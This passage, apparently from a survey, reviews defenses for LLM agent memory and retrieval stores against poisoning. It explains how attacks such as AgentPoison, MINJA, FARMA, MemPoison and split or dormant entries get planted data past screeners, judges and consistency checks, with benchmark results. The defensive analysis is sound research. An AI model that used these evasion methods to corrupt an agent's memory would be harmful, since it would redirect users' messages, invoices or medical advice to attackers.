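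Shen and colleagues also tested an attack designed against the contradiction checker, in which the planted answer names both the right answer and the wrong one. The checker rarely treats this as a contradiction. When the planted document was ranked first, it got into the final selection for 72% of questions instead of 61%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model tended to choose the right answer. This result is less reassuring when the attacker wants to add information instead of replacing it. A planted rule that proposals also go to a second address contradicts nothing in the genuine records, and an assistant that accepts both will send proposals to that address too.

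### A-MemGuard: comparing what memories lead to

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, apply the idea to agent memory. Their example is a stored rule to prioritize urgent-looking emails, which seems sensible but is harmful when the email is a phishing attempt. They argue that checking the rule alone will miss this problem, but comparing it with what other memories suggest in the same situation may reveal it.

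When the agent receives a task, A-MemGuard fetches four related memories. For each one, the model writes out its reasoning from that memory to a response, then condenses this into a chain of people, things and relations. An LLM judge reads all four chains, writes a consensus plan, and compares each chain with it. The software then removes any memory whose chain doesn't fit the plan.

The rejected chain goes into a separate store of lessons. Before the agent acts, the software checks whether any lessons resemble the agent's plan and, if so, makes the agent revise the plan. This is meant to stop a loop in which the agent saves a corrupted result as a precedent and then relies on it.

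The isolation is weaker than in RobustRAG. The judge sees all the chains at once when it writes the consensus, so a poisoned chain can influence the standard the software will apply to it. There is no proven limit on that influence.

Wei and colleagues tested the system with AgentPoison, which plants records that the system retrieves when it sees a trigger phrase, and with a MINJA-style indirect attack. The table shows end-to-end attack success. DPR and REALM are two ways of searching the memory. In the audit, an LLM reads the retrieved memories and deletes anything manipulative.

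| Attack and task | GPT-4o-mini: no defense | Audit | A-MemGuard | Llama 8B: no defense | Audit | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records, DPR | 100% | 100% | 36.2% | 100% | 72.3% | 36.2% |
| AgentPoison, health records, REALM | 100% | 100% | 12.8% | 100% | 100% | 6.4% |
| AgentPoison, general questions, DPR | 36.0% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| AgentPoison, general questions, REALM | 28.2% | 26.3% | 18.0% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
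| Indirect attack, exam questions | 66.7% | 56.7% | 25.6% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 23.3% |

The headline claim that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95% matches the results for an earlier stage of the attack, retrieval of the poisoned record, where the rate on health records fell from 100% to about 2%. End to end, 36.2% of attacks on health records still succeeded with DPR. It is unclear why so many succeeded when so few poisoned records were retrieved. The measure may count some ordinary wrong answers as successful attacks. The sample also looks small, since the health-record percentages in the table are consistent with 47 test questions, in which case 36.2% would be 17 questions.

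A-MemGuard roughly doubled the agent's token use, from 3,600 to 7,800. Its effect on ordinary accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 percentage points on health records to a gain of 14.1 on general questions.

The number of memories compared made the largest difference. With Llama and DPR on health records, attack success was 42.1% with two memories, 36.2% with four and 4.3% with eight. With only two memories, a disagreement doesn't indicate which one is wrong.

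### Do LLM detectors miss 66% of poisoned entries?

Wei and colleagues argue against checking entries one at a time, citing the often-repeated figure that even advanced LLM detectors miss 66% of poisoned memory entries. Their source, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), does report an average miss rate of 0.660, with a false positive rate of 0.200.

The measurement is narrower than the quotation suggests, because the detectors judged whether action plans an agent had already fetched from memory departed from what was expected, and did not screen new facts or preferences before storage. The 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their miss rates are almost identical, from 65.4% for Llama 3 8B to 67.1% for Qwen2 72B, with GPT-4o at 66.4%. Models of such different ability would normally differ more, so the result probably reflects the prompt or the test cases more than the limits of language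 models. PromptArmor's very different results on Dash and colleagues' benchmark and on GhostWriter's polite emails also show that no single miss rate applies to LLM detectors in general.

### The need for an honest majority

A-MemGuard is hard to apply to memories of plain facts, such as a colleague's email address, mainly because there is usually only one memory of the address, so there is nothing to compare it with. The GhostWriter paper, *When Agents Remember Too Much*, argues that A-MemGuard doesn't apply to such memories because they have no comparable reasoning paths. That is slightly too strong, since a model can still work out what each memory would lead it to do, such as sending a message to one address or another, and compare those actions.

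When there is only one memory, there is nothing to compare it with. In that case, the version of A-MemGuard that Pan and colleagues adapted for their benchmark skips the check and lets the record through without marking it as safe. This is accurate, since the entry was not checked, but the agent still uses it.

When several memories are compared, most of them must be honest for the comparison to work. Wei and colleagues assume this because an attacker who plants only a few records is harder to notice, but an attacker may still prefer to plant many. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails against FARMA, which fills the store with forged entries that agree with one another until they become the consensus. The software would then save the honest reasoning in the lesson store as a mistake to avoid.

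Even when most entries in a store are clean, clean entries may not be a majority of those retrieved. *SMSR* (2026) cites the MemoryGraft attack, in which ten poisoned records in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved. If each of four retrieved memories independently had a 48% chance of being poisoned, at least two would be poisoned in about two-thirds of lookups.

Both RAG systems and A-MemGuard compare entries when someone asks a question. A screener could make the same comparison before storage by working out which question a candidate entry would answer. For a note that a client's invoices go to a new address, the question is where that client's invoices go. The screener would fetch the stored entries relevant to that question, have a model answer it from each one alone, and check whether the candidate agrees. Nobody in this literature has measured such a check, but its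 requirements are clear from the versions that run at question time.

This method would work best where many independent records bear on the same point, as with a patient whose file number appears in dozens of past queries. A candidate that redirects that patient's queries to another file would stand out. But five notes that the assistant extracted from one email count as only one independent record, and an attacker with three accounts can supply three records that falsely appear independent. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in the metadata of entries, while existing defenses look only at content.

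Even entries from honest, independent sources can be out of date. When a client really does move offices, the first correct entry contradicts every older one, and a majority rule would reject it. Disagreement with stored entries is therefore a reason to hold a candidate for confirmation rather than reject it.

Comparison gives the screener no evidence for or against a new or private fact, because no other entry covers it. For example, a user may mention a medicine allergy only once, and the first note about a new colleague is the only note about them. A planted entry of either kind also has no other entry to be compared with, so the screener can't tell it from a real one this way.

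## Checking claims against trusted sources and earlier memory

When only one stored entry contains a fact, the others can't confirm it, but an outside source sometimes can. For example, a company directory may list a new colleague whom the assistant has read about in only one email. A screener that uses such sources splits the proposed entry into individual claims, looks for evidence on each, labels each claim supported, contradicted or unknown, and then decides what to do with the entry.

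Most tools for these checks come from research on whether AI-written text agrees with its source documents. With memory, a claim that contradicts an earlier entry may be an attack or a legitimate update, a problem that is rare in that research.

### From an entry to a verdict

An email might lead the assistant to propose the entry "Priya leads the billing team, moved to the Leeds office in May and has a new email address." The first two claims may be true and the third planted. Judging the sentence as a whole is risky because strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, as *CREDENCE* (2026) explains.

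An entailment model can compare each claim with the evidence. It reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second (entailment), that it contradicts the second, or that it does neither. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a complete pipeline called HallDetect. A small LLM copies the claims out of a text word for word. The software cuts the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives 31 pieces of different lengths, so that it can find evidence in one sentence or spread over a page. The score of a claim c, compared with every piece k, is

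Score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c)

where each maximum runs over all the pieces. A supported claim scores near 1, a contradicted one near −1, and one that the source never mentions near 0. HallDetect flags the whole text if any claim scores zero or less, or if the geometric mean of the scores is below 0.5.

On a set of news summaries, the same entailment model caught 51.7% of the unfaithful ones when it judged each summary whole, and 83.3% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. HallDetect, with Gemma 2 extracting the claims, caught 96.1%, but only 64.3% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. Because HallDetect splits both the summary and the source, the comparison can't show which of the two changes helped.

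A memory screener needs a different final step from a summary checker. Everything in a summary should come from its source, so a claim the source doesn't mention is an error, but a useful memory is often new. If one claim scores 0.93 and another 0.01, their geometric mean is about 0.10, so HallDetect would flag the entry even if the second claim is new rather than contradicted. *CREDENCE* uses a majority rule, which would accept the false address because the other two claims about Priya are true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) accepts a text only if every part has support. A screener can instead judge each claim separately, storing Priya's team and office and holding the address.

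Splitting helps only if the software finds the right evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news. When the model received correct labels for the parts and evidence that people had matched to each one, its F1 score rose from 0.564 to 0.627. With labels the model predicted itself and the same undivided evidence for every part, F1 was 0.434 on a smaller test set. For Priya's address, the right evidence is the email field of her directory record, not every page that mentions her.

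### How often the checkers are right

LLM-AggreFact, a common test of such checkers, has 29,320 claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by an accompanying document. Unsupported claims include those the document contradicts and those it doesn't mention. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Random guessing therefore scores 50%.

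The best checkers score just under 80%. According to *ThinknCheck* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters reached 78.1%, against 77.4% for MiniCheck, a well-known checker seven times its size. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) combined three models and reached 79.5% in November 2026, matching the best single model on the public leaderboard. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they published every prediction so others can check the score.

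The average doesn't show the trade-off between rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, while one of its three models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%. At GauntletScore's rates, a screener would wrongly flag nearly one in five supported claims and miss nearly one in four unsupported ones.

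Some material is much harder to check. On long news articles with summaries that were mostly right, GauntletScore caught only 33 of 57 unsupported summaries. An honest-looking email with one false address poses a similar problem. On scientific claims, MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and the smaller model scored 64.7%. None of these tests included an attacker who worded claims to mislead the checker.

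An exact lookup avoids many of these errors. Once the software has found Priya's record, ordinary code can compare two email addresses without any language model.

### Public facts, company facts and preferences

The right reference depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Where to check it | If the check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fact | The maximum dose of a medicine | Official guidance, reference works | Hold it if an error could do harm |
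| Organizational fact | A colleague's email address | Staff directory, customer database | Ask whoever maintains the record |
| Private preference | The user wants metric units | The user's own messages | Ask the user if the effect is serious |

Public facts can be checked against many sources, but these vary in quality, and an attacker could have published one of them. Organizational facts often have one official record, as in Sunil and colleagues' proposal to check patient redirections against a fixed database. Only the user can confirm a private preference, such as skipping 2FA, even if many web pages recommend it.

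One entry can combine several kinds of claims. "Send my invoices to my accountant at this address" contains a preference that only the user can confirm and an address that might be in a customer database. The screener therefore has to split the entry into claims and sort them by kind. Sorting also protects privacy, because a screener that searched the web for every claim would disclose the user's allergies and travel plans to the search provider.

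### The Trustworthy RAG evaluation agent

Many systems have no trusted reference and check passages only against one another and the model's answer. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, measured how far this gets. Their evaluation agent examines the passages retrieved for a question, then the answer, and computes a Trust Index:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the passages support the answer, and C measures how well the passages agree with one another. P estimates the probability of poisoning from signs such as override phrases, odd formatting, internal contradictions and unusual embeddings. The agent flags the result if T falls below 0.5.

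Because P has a weight of only 0.25, the other two terms can keep T high even when a passage is an obvious attack. The agent therefore multiplies T by a reduction factor whenever P exceeds 0.7. In Giri and colleagues' example, a passage with P = 0.9 has a T of 0.59, which would pass, but the factor of 0.733 lowers it to 0.43.

The tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and 40 secure-coding rules that Giri and colleagues wrote from two public catalogs of software weaknesses. They altered 30% of the documents in each test. The table shows the share of poisoned samples caught when Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers.

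| Change to the document | TruthfulQA | Secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| An added instruction | 100% | 100% |
| An added contradicting statement | 53.3% | 0% |
| A name or number replaced in place | 0% | 58.3% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20.0% | 0% |
| A mixture of these | 40.0% | 8.3% |

The agent reliably caught unsafe coding advice added as a directive introduced by "CORRECTION:", but it missed every rule that merely presented an insecure practice as acceptable. It caught more than half of the replaced values in the coding rules, but about 70% of its alarms in that test were false. The samples are small, with about 15 poisoned cases in each TruthfulQA run.

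Across three models, the Trust Index had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.81, so it is informative. But the threshold didn't transfer between models, because Qwen's cautious phrasing lowered the scores of honest answers. On FEVER, a set of claims drawn from Wikipedia, accuracy was 73%, below the 85% that calling every sample clean would have scored.

The weak results follow from the design. If a model repeats a planted claim, the planted passage fully supports the answer, so F is high. Using F alone, the agent caught none of the poisoned samples. Giri and colleagues conclude that detecting edits made in place requires outside knowledge, and suggest using the public database Wikidata.

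The entailment model they used gave contradiction probabilities near 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts. A screener should therefore establish that a new memory and an old one concern the same attribute of the same person before checking whether they conflict.

### A changed address: update or attack

Even a perfect contradiction detector couldn't tell whether Priya has really changed her address, because a genuine announcement and a planted one both contradict the stored address. What happens next depends on the policy:

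| Policy | If the change is real | If an attacker wrote the email |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old address | Messages go to a mailbox she no longer uses | The attack fails |
| Take the new address | The assistant is correct at once | Her messages go to the attacker |
| Hold both until the directory confirms | The old address stays in use for a while | The attack fails if the directory is correct |

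In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) simulated repeated attempts to overwrite a fact that four trusted reports had established. When the newest report always took precedence, one false report was enough to overwrite the fact. A majority rule preserved it against three false reports but not ten.

Singh's own method sets each report's reliability to the lower of two scores, one for how much the system trusts the source and one for how confident the wording is. Wording alone is a poor guide, since Singh's extractor gave confidently phrased false reports an average reliability of 0.96. When source trust was capped at 0.2, even 50 false reports never changed the stored fact.

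The arithmetic explains both the strength and the weakness of this method. If only two addresses are possible, each report multiplies the odds of the address it names by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2 the factor is 1/4, so every repetition makes the false address less likely. At 0.5 a report has no effect. At 0.6 the factor is 1.5, and 22 reports would outweigh four trusted ones with a reliability of 0.9. But when the address really has changed, a report of the new one through a channel with r = 0.2 also makes it less likely, so the method in effect keeps the old address. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with trust 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

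Holding both gives the screener time to get better evidence. It stores the new address as pending, along with its source and date, and looks up Priya in the directory. If the directory is out of date, the user can call her on a known number. Replying to the email would not verify the change, because an attacker would receive the reply and confirm it.

The pending address has to stay out of ordinary retrieval, because an assistant that sees two addresses for Priya may well pick the wrong one. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), responses using Mem0 were correct 53.1% of the time when it retrieved only the updated memory, but 26.4% when it also retrieved the old one.

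Some updates invalidate a stored entry without mentioning it. If Priya leaves the company, her work address becomes useless, though no new address contradicts it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly invalidates an old memory, and the best model tested answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. A screener that compares one field at a time would miss such conflicts, whether the new information is genuine or planted.

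### SAGE-Mem: evidence before belief

*Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026), presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, describes SAGE-Mem, which builds the holding policy into the memory itself. SAGE-Mem is unrelated to SAFE-Mem. It checks incoming observations before admitting them and keeps evidence separate from belief. An observation from a conversation, web page or image may enter as evidence, but SAGE-Mem promotes it to belief only if it has sufficient independent support and nothing conflicts with it. At retrieval, the system uses each memory's origin to decide whether that memory may support an answer.

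The email about Priya would remain evidence until an independent source supported it. But taken literally, the last condition would also block her real new address, because it conflicts with the old one. An operator would need another rule for retiring outdated beliefs based on the directory.

Pandey tested the system on two benchmarks. LoCoMo-Adv adds unsupported content to long conversations that include images. MM-BrowseComp-Adv plants false content in web browsing sessions, including in image captions and in text that software extracts from images. MMA, the comparison system, defends only at retrieval, and BrowseGuard-Extended is a version of SAGE-Mem's write policy for browsing. In the table, "completion" is a system's score on harmless tasks during an attack.

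| Benchmark | System | Completion | Attacks stored | Attacks retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Adv | MMA | 0.655 | 100% | 15.8% |
| LoCoMo-Adv | RSum | 0.410 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| LoCoMo-Adv | SAGE-Mem | 0.418 | 0.4% | At most 0.2% |
| Browsing, five attacks | MMA | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Browsing, five attacks | SAGE-Mem | 0.198 | 25.5% | 56.4% |
| Browsing, five attacks | BrowseGuard-Extended | 0.095 | 3.7% | 36.9% |

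These figures come from the project's website. The conference abstract of *Before It Persists* gives slightly different ones for LoCoMo-Adv: SAGE-Mem stored no attacks and scored 0.460 on completion, compared with 0.642 for the retrieval-time system. Across both sets of figures, SAGE-Mem's completion score was 28% to 36% lower than the retrieval-time system's. RSum, another comparison system, stored as few attacks as SAGE-Mem, so the benchmark doesn't show how much separating evidence from belief contributes.

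In browsing, the result depended on the attack. BrowseGuard blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer directly or in paraphrase, and its completion score was 0.155, compared with 0.160 without an attack. On the wider set of five attacks, the extended version stored few planted entries but still retrieved 36.9%, and its completion score was half of SAGE-Mem's. Blocking a write therefore didn't always keep planted content from being available later.

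### Copies that look like independent sources

Promotion rules like SAGE-Mem's depend on what counts as independent support. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a memory that keeps rival conclusions with probabilities and merges new evidence by a noisy-OR rule. In its standard form, the rule combines n reports of strength p into

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five reports with a strength of 0.3 each combine to 0.83, which is reasonable if five people each saw something for themselves. If five websites copied one press release, their combined strength is still only 0.3.

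Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, built a policy called GovMem to handle this. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, looks for counterevidence, and then stores the entry, rejects it or sends it to a person. In synthetic tests, 59.7% of the entries stored by simple repetition counting were unsafe, compared with 4.0% under GovMem. Qi and colleagues also tested several policies on 120 candidate memories from their own agents' records, which people had labeled:

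| Policy | Unsafe share of stored entries | Safe entries stored automatically | Candidates sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review everything without independent support | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem's 3.2% is one unsafe entry out of 31. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the simple rule of reviewing every entry that lacks independent support was about as safe and stored nearly twice as many of the good entries. An operator could start with that rule, provided the system records where each observation came from.

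A harder test used 133 candidates from other coding agents' records, chosen because they were suspicious or borderline. Two human reviewers found none of them safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed an automatic verification check, often because it counted routine output from testing software as proof. The reviewers initially agreed on only 78 of the 133 labels, but most of their disagreements were over whether to reject an entry or review it further, and they never both considered a candidate safe.

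### References that are wrong or late

If an attacker can change the reference, the check will approve the planted claim and reject the true one. Instructing a model to follow its sources strictly makes this worse. *RAG-Stress* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly without documents and gave the models evidence for a false answer. Across fifteen systems, models told to follow the evidence strictly adopted the false answer 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often, depending on the question set, than models given softer instructions.

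References written in good faith also disagree. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested RAG methods on 100 questions where real web pages conflicted. Ordinary RAG answered 48% correctly, ReliabilityRAG 56% and the best method 59%. For public facts, a screener should therefore prefer a short list of chosen references to whatever a web search returns.

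The people and programs that propose entries shouldn't be able to edit the reference. A wiki that the assistant writes to is a poor check on the assistant's memory, because a false claim could be planted in the wiki first and then used to confirm the same claim in memory. The same problem arises when a trusted tool passes on untrusted text. In Singh's simulation, false reports succeeded 100% of the time when they were given the tool's trust level, and none succeeded when they kept the low trust level of their original source. Singh didn't build the source tracking that a real system would need to preserve those original trust levels.

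References also lag behind events. In Akhter and colleagues' rumor collection, where the evidence came from news published within two days of each event, human annotators had to mark 34% of the individual claims unverified. Qwen3-14B, which could also answer "unverified", identified only 31% of the false claims, and only 28% of the claims it called false were false. Forcing a verdict on such claims would reject true news and accept false reports. Akhter and colleagues found that leaving a claim unverified can do less damage to the overall verdict than labeling it wrongly.

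A memory screener should set a date to recheck any claim it can't yet confirm or refute. The directory may list Priya's new address by next week, and until then the assistant can tell the user that an email announced a change. A private client's new address may never appear in a directory, so the user would have to confirm it with the client.

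## Attacks spread over several harmless-looking entries

A screener that judges entries one at a time can be right about each of them and still let a dangerous combination into memory. In an invented example, an email in March leads the assistant to note that Dana now handles accounts at Northfield Paper, one of the user's suppliers, along with her address. In April, another message leads it to note that the user forwards Northfield's invoices to the accounts contact for checking as soon as they arrive, without being asked.

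The March note does little by itself, because the user would see Dana's address before approving a message to her. The April note by itself only returns invoices to the company that issued them. But if Dana's address belongs to an attacker, the two notes together send the attacker every invoice without the user seeing where they go.

If the user really has this habit, the attacker needs to plant only the false contact. The user might also adopt the habit in April, which would make the March note more dangerous even though nobody has edited it. A rule that holds every new outside recipient would stop the false contact, but it would also hold every legitimate one.

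Attacks can hide from a single-entry check in several ways:

| Form | What the check reads | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that combine | A plausible fact or habit | Other entries the assistant will read with it |
| Repetition before a summary | One ordinary sentence | How often the claim appeared in the original text, and from how many sources |
| Gradual shortening | A final version with no odd wording | Longer versions that came earlier from the same account |
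| Coordinated accounts | An ordinary entry from an ordinary account | Timing and context shared with other entries |

Repetition works because a model summarizing a session tends to treat a repeated claim as important. Dash and colleagues distinguish identical statements from paraphrases of one claim. Software can easily count exact copies, but it needs embeddings or a language model to group paraphrases. In both cases it has to count before the model writes the summary, because the summary doesn't record how often the claim appeared.

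When an attacker gradually shortens an entry, as in MINJA, the earliest version is the easiest to recognize. A screener that keeps a history for each account could hold back a short entry because it repeats a longer one that it has already flagged.

### How well write-time checks stop split attacks

The *MemPoison* benchmark has 353 cases with a single harmful entry, 253 with a harmful claim split over several entries, and 621 with a dormant entry that takes effect only in a certain situation. In one split case, three messages mention that a company has two systems for releasing software, that the newer one is faster, and that it has a certain address. The attacker controls that address.

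The researchers ran the cases on ten models and three kinds of memory store. The table shows how often the answer matched the attacker's goal.

| Defense | Single entry | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| LLM judge before storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| PromptGuard before storage | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
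| Lower search ranking for less trusted sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and lower ranking | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented about 90% of the successful single-entry attacks but only 56% of the split ones. The LLM judge prevented 73% of the single-entry attacks, 57% of the split ones and 75% of the dormant ones, so delaying an attack doesn't hide it from a judge as splitting does. In the benchmark's example of a dormant attack, the entry is an instruction to the assistant to send a copy of a monthly financial report to an outside address. The judge can read the whole instruction, even though it has no effect until the end of the month.

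Splitting also makes an attack harder to carry out, because the search must fetch all the pieces together. The benchmark gave the model only three records per question. Under the write-time defenses, 38.6% of the split attacks had every piece stored but not retrieved together. When the search did fetch all the pieces, they moved the answer toward the attacker's goal 83.6% of the time. Source ranking hardly affected single entries but cut the success of split attacks by two-thirds, because pushing one piece out of the top three is enough to disrupt the attack. An agent like HERMES, which loads its entire memory, would lose this protection.

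The consistency check may be less practical than it appears from its reported figures, because it could reject genuine updates. It adds up a candidate entry's word overlap with a trusted memory, any mismatch in addresses, and words that signal change, such as "replace" or "switch". An entry reporting a supplier's genuine change of address has all three. The researchers wrote the honest background records into memory without this check, so the 93.7% accuracy they report on clean tasks doesn't measure how often the check rejects a real update.

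### Attacks without a false entry

Pan and colleagues tested attacks in which every record is genuine. In one, the attacker influences which past experiences the agent keeps. On the same set of decisions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly 28.8% of the time after learning from the attacker's selection and 96.2% of the time after learning from all the experiences. The full set is larger as well as less biased, so the gap overstates the effect of biased selection.

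In another attack, the agent keeps the same experiences but processes them in an order that favors the attacker. DeepSeek behaved correctly 42.1% of the time under this attack, compared with 77.5% when the order was random. A-MemGuard, which compares what related memories lead to, cut the attack's success rate from 56.8% to 21.4%. It didn't reduce the success rate of biased selection, which went from 68.9% to 69.9%, presumably because it can't compare an entry with experiences that the agent never kept.

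Shuffling experiences before the agent draws lessons from them would be an easy defense against an attacker who chooses their order, but it would cause errors when a later experience is meant to replace an earlier one. Pan and colleagues used random orders only as a control. They also assumed that the attacker can influence the order and did not measure how hard that would be.

### What survives selective storage

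*MemPoison* (Hongtao Wang, Se Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an attack unrelated to the benchmark. It plants only one entry, but the experiments show what happens to an attack made of parts when the memory software stores selectively. The attack combines a trigger, which is a short phrase that will later bring up the memory, with a payload, which is the harmful content.

When software such as Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation, it may drop the trigger as irrelevant, reword it, or store it apart from the payload. In tests, simply placing the trigger next to the payload led Mem0 to store both in 49% to 58% of attempts, but the attack never changed an answer. Extraction also weakened MINJA, which changed at most 14% of answers on Mem0.

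The new attack links trigger and payload in one meaningful statement, so that the software treats them as a single fact. The trigger also resembles a name, which a rewriting model tends to leave alone. The researchers planted one such entry among 2,000 honest ones and tested personal, medical and financial assistants with questions that contained the trigger:

| Memory system | Trigger and payload stored | Answers changed |
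|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98–100% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 91–100% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 94–98% | 91–95% |

Later consolidation of the software's notes didn't remove the entry. After 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% after ten rounds to 81% after 40, so consolidation damaged the legitimate memories more than the planted one.

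The researchers tested two defenses, perplexity filtering and paraphrasing. A strict perplexity filter reduced the attack's success rate to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%. With a looser threshold, accuracy was 85% and the attack succeeded 87% of the time. Paraphrasing both the entries and the questions left the attack's success rate at 77% to 89%, depending on the paraphrasing model. The researchers didn't test a source check or a judge that reads each candidate entry, either of which might have worked better.

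A trial on HERMES suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on which model decides what to store. The attacker used the ordinary chat window and presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 and at least 96% for four other models. In a separate experiment, where Claude only answered questions and other software wrote the memories, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Claude seems to have been much better at refusing the entry than at ignoring it once stored, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

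### Which entries to judge together

Judging entries in combination could reveal split attacks, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all. A store of n entries contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 1,000 entries, that is 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At one second per judgment, the triples would take more than five years.

A write-time check needs to cover only the combinations that include the new entry. Even so, adding an entry to a store of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples. At one second per combination, checking the pairs would take about 17 minutes and checking the triples nearly six days.

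The screener therefore has to choose which stored entries to check alongside the candidate. It can put the candidate and its ten nearest neighbors into one prompt, which covers ten pairs and 45 triples that include the candidate in a single call. The judge can then catch an attack only if the neighbor search retrieves the other entries involved. Both notes in the invented example name Northfield, so the search would probably retrieve the April note. If that note were about suppliers in general, ten notes about paper orders might rank above it and keep it out of the prompt.

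A second search could look for entries by their effect. Most memories don't let the assistant act without asking, so an operator could keep a separate list of those that do and compare every new contact or address with it. If 20 of the 1,000 entries were on the list, each new contact or address would add 20 pairs to check. A third option is to run the search the assistant would run for a likely task, such as forwarding a Northfield invoice, because the pieces do harm only if the assistant reads them together.

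The judge's question also has to change. If asked whether the new contact is suspicious, the judge may correctly answer no. It should instead be asked what the new entry would let the assistant do that it couldn't do before. With the invented pair, the assistant could send invoices to an unconfirmed address without the user seeing them.

None of these studies measures such a check on split attacks. The judge in the *MemPoison* benchmark comes closest, since it received a shortened summary of existing memory with each candidate. Even so, 22.4% of the split attacks succeeded. A summary can easily leave out the one note that matters, and the judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B.

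More evidence comes from research on harmful chatbot requests split over separate sessions. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) built such requests from 24 reported cyberattack campaigns. A judge that read single prompts did about as well as chance, while detectors that linked a user's sessions had F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. The comparison favors the linked detectors because the researchers had rewritten the harmful fragments until the judge accepted them. The detectors may also have learned to recognize differences in how the harmful and harmless sessions were made, since a language model generated the harmless ones separately.

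### After a merge

If the memory software combines the two notes into "Forward Northfield's invoices to Dana at this address without asking," the whole attack is in one entry. It is then easiest to catch from what the entry would cause, but the screener can do this only if it treats the merged text as a new candidate.

Checking the wording alone may not catch the attack. The merged note is a genuine summary written by the assistant, and *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a summary of poisoned text can look exactly like a summary of harmless text, so the system needs to know where each came from to tell them apart. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) uses the term "laundering" for losing track of the fact that a text came from an untrusted source. This can happen when the assistant rewrites the text, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several planted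 entries seem to confirm one another.

Louck tested defenses on eight models with attacks aimed at actions such as payments. A defense that scored how trustworthy the content looked stopped every direct attack, but 68% of laundered attacks succeeded, the same rate as with no defense. Tuning an LLM judge didn't solve the problem in a test on three models. One setting allowed every legitimate action but also let through 25.9% of the laundered attacks. Another cut this to 3.7% but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions.

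Louck's system, TMA-NM, gives every derived entry the lowest trust level among its sources. An entry with an untrusted source can't cause a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support the action or the user approves it. No attack succeeded, even when Mem0 rewrote the entries, and the system still allowed legitimate actions that had such support. This result follows largely from the rule itself, provided the trust labels are correct. TMA-NM applies the check when the assistant is about to act, so it doesn't keep poisoned entries out of memory or stop them from biasing ordinary answers.

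Under this rule, the merged Northfield note would inherit the email's low trust, and the assistant would have to ask before forwarding anything. But if the habit was real, merging the user's own instruction with a stranger's claim would take away the instruction's authority. It would be better not to merge entries with different trust levels. When the software does merge entries, it should keep the originals, which also makes it possible to undo a bad merge. Lin and colleagues list version records among the features that allow this kind of rollback.

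### Limits on writing, and MemShield

An operator can also limit how many entries one source may add in a given period. This makes attacks that depend on volume harder, such as FARMA, the flood of forged entries described in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*. It does little against the Northfield pair, which needs only two entries. A limit strict enough to stop two notes a month from one correspondent would also block ordinary business.

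MemShield, which Deshmukh and Das presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, looks for signs of coordination in the entries' metadata, which records who wrote each one, when, and in what context. It has three tiers and runs when the assistant retrieves memories, usually four at a time.

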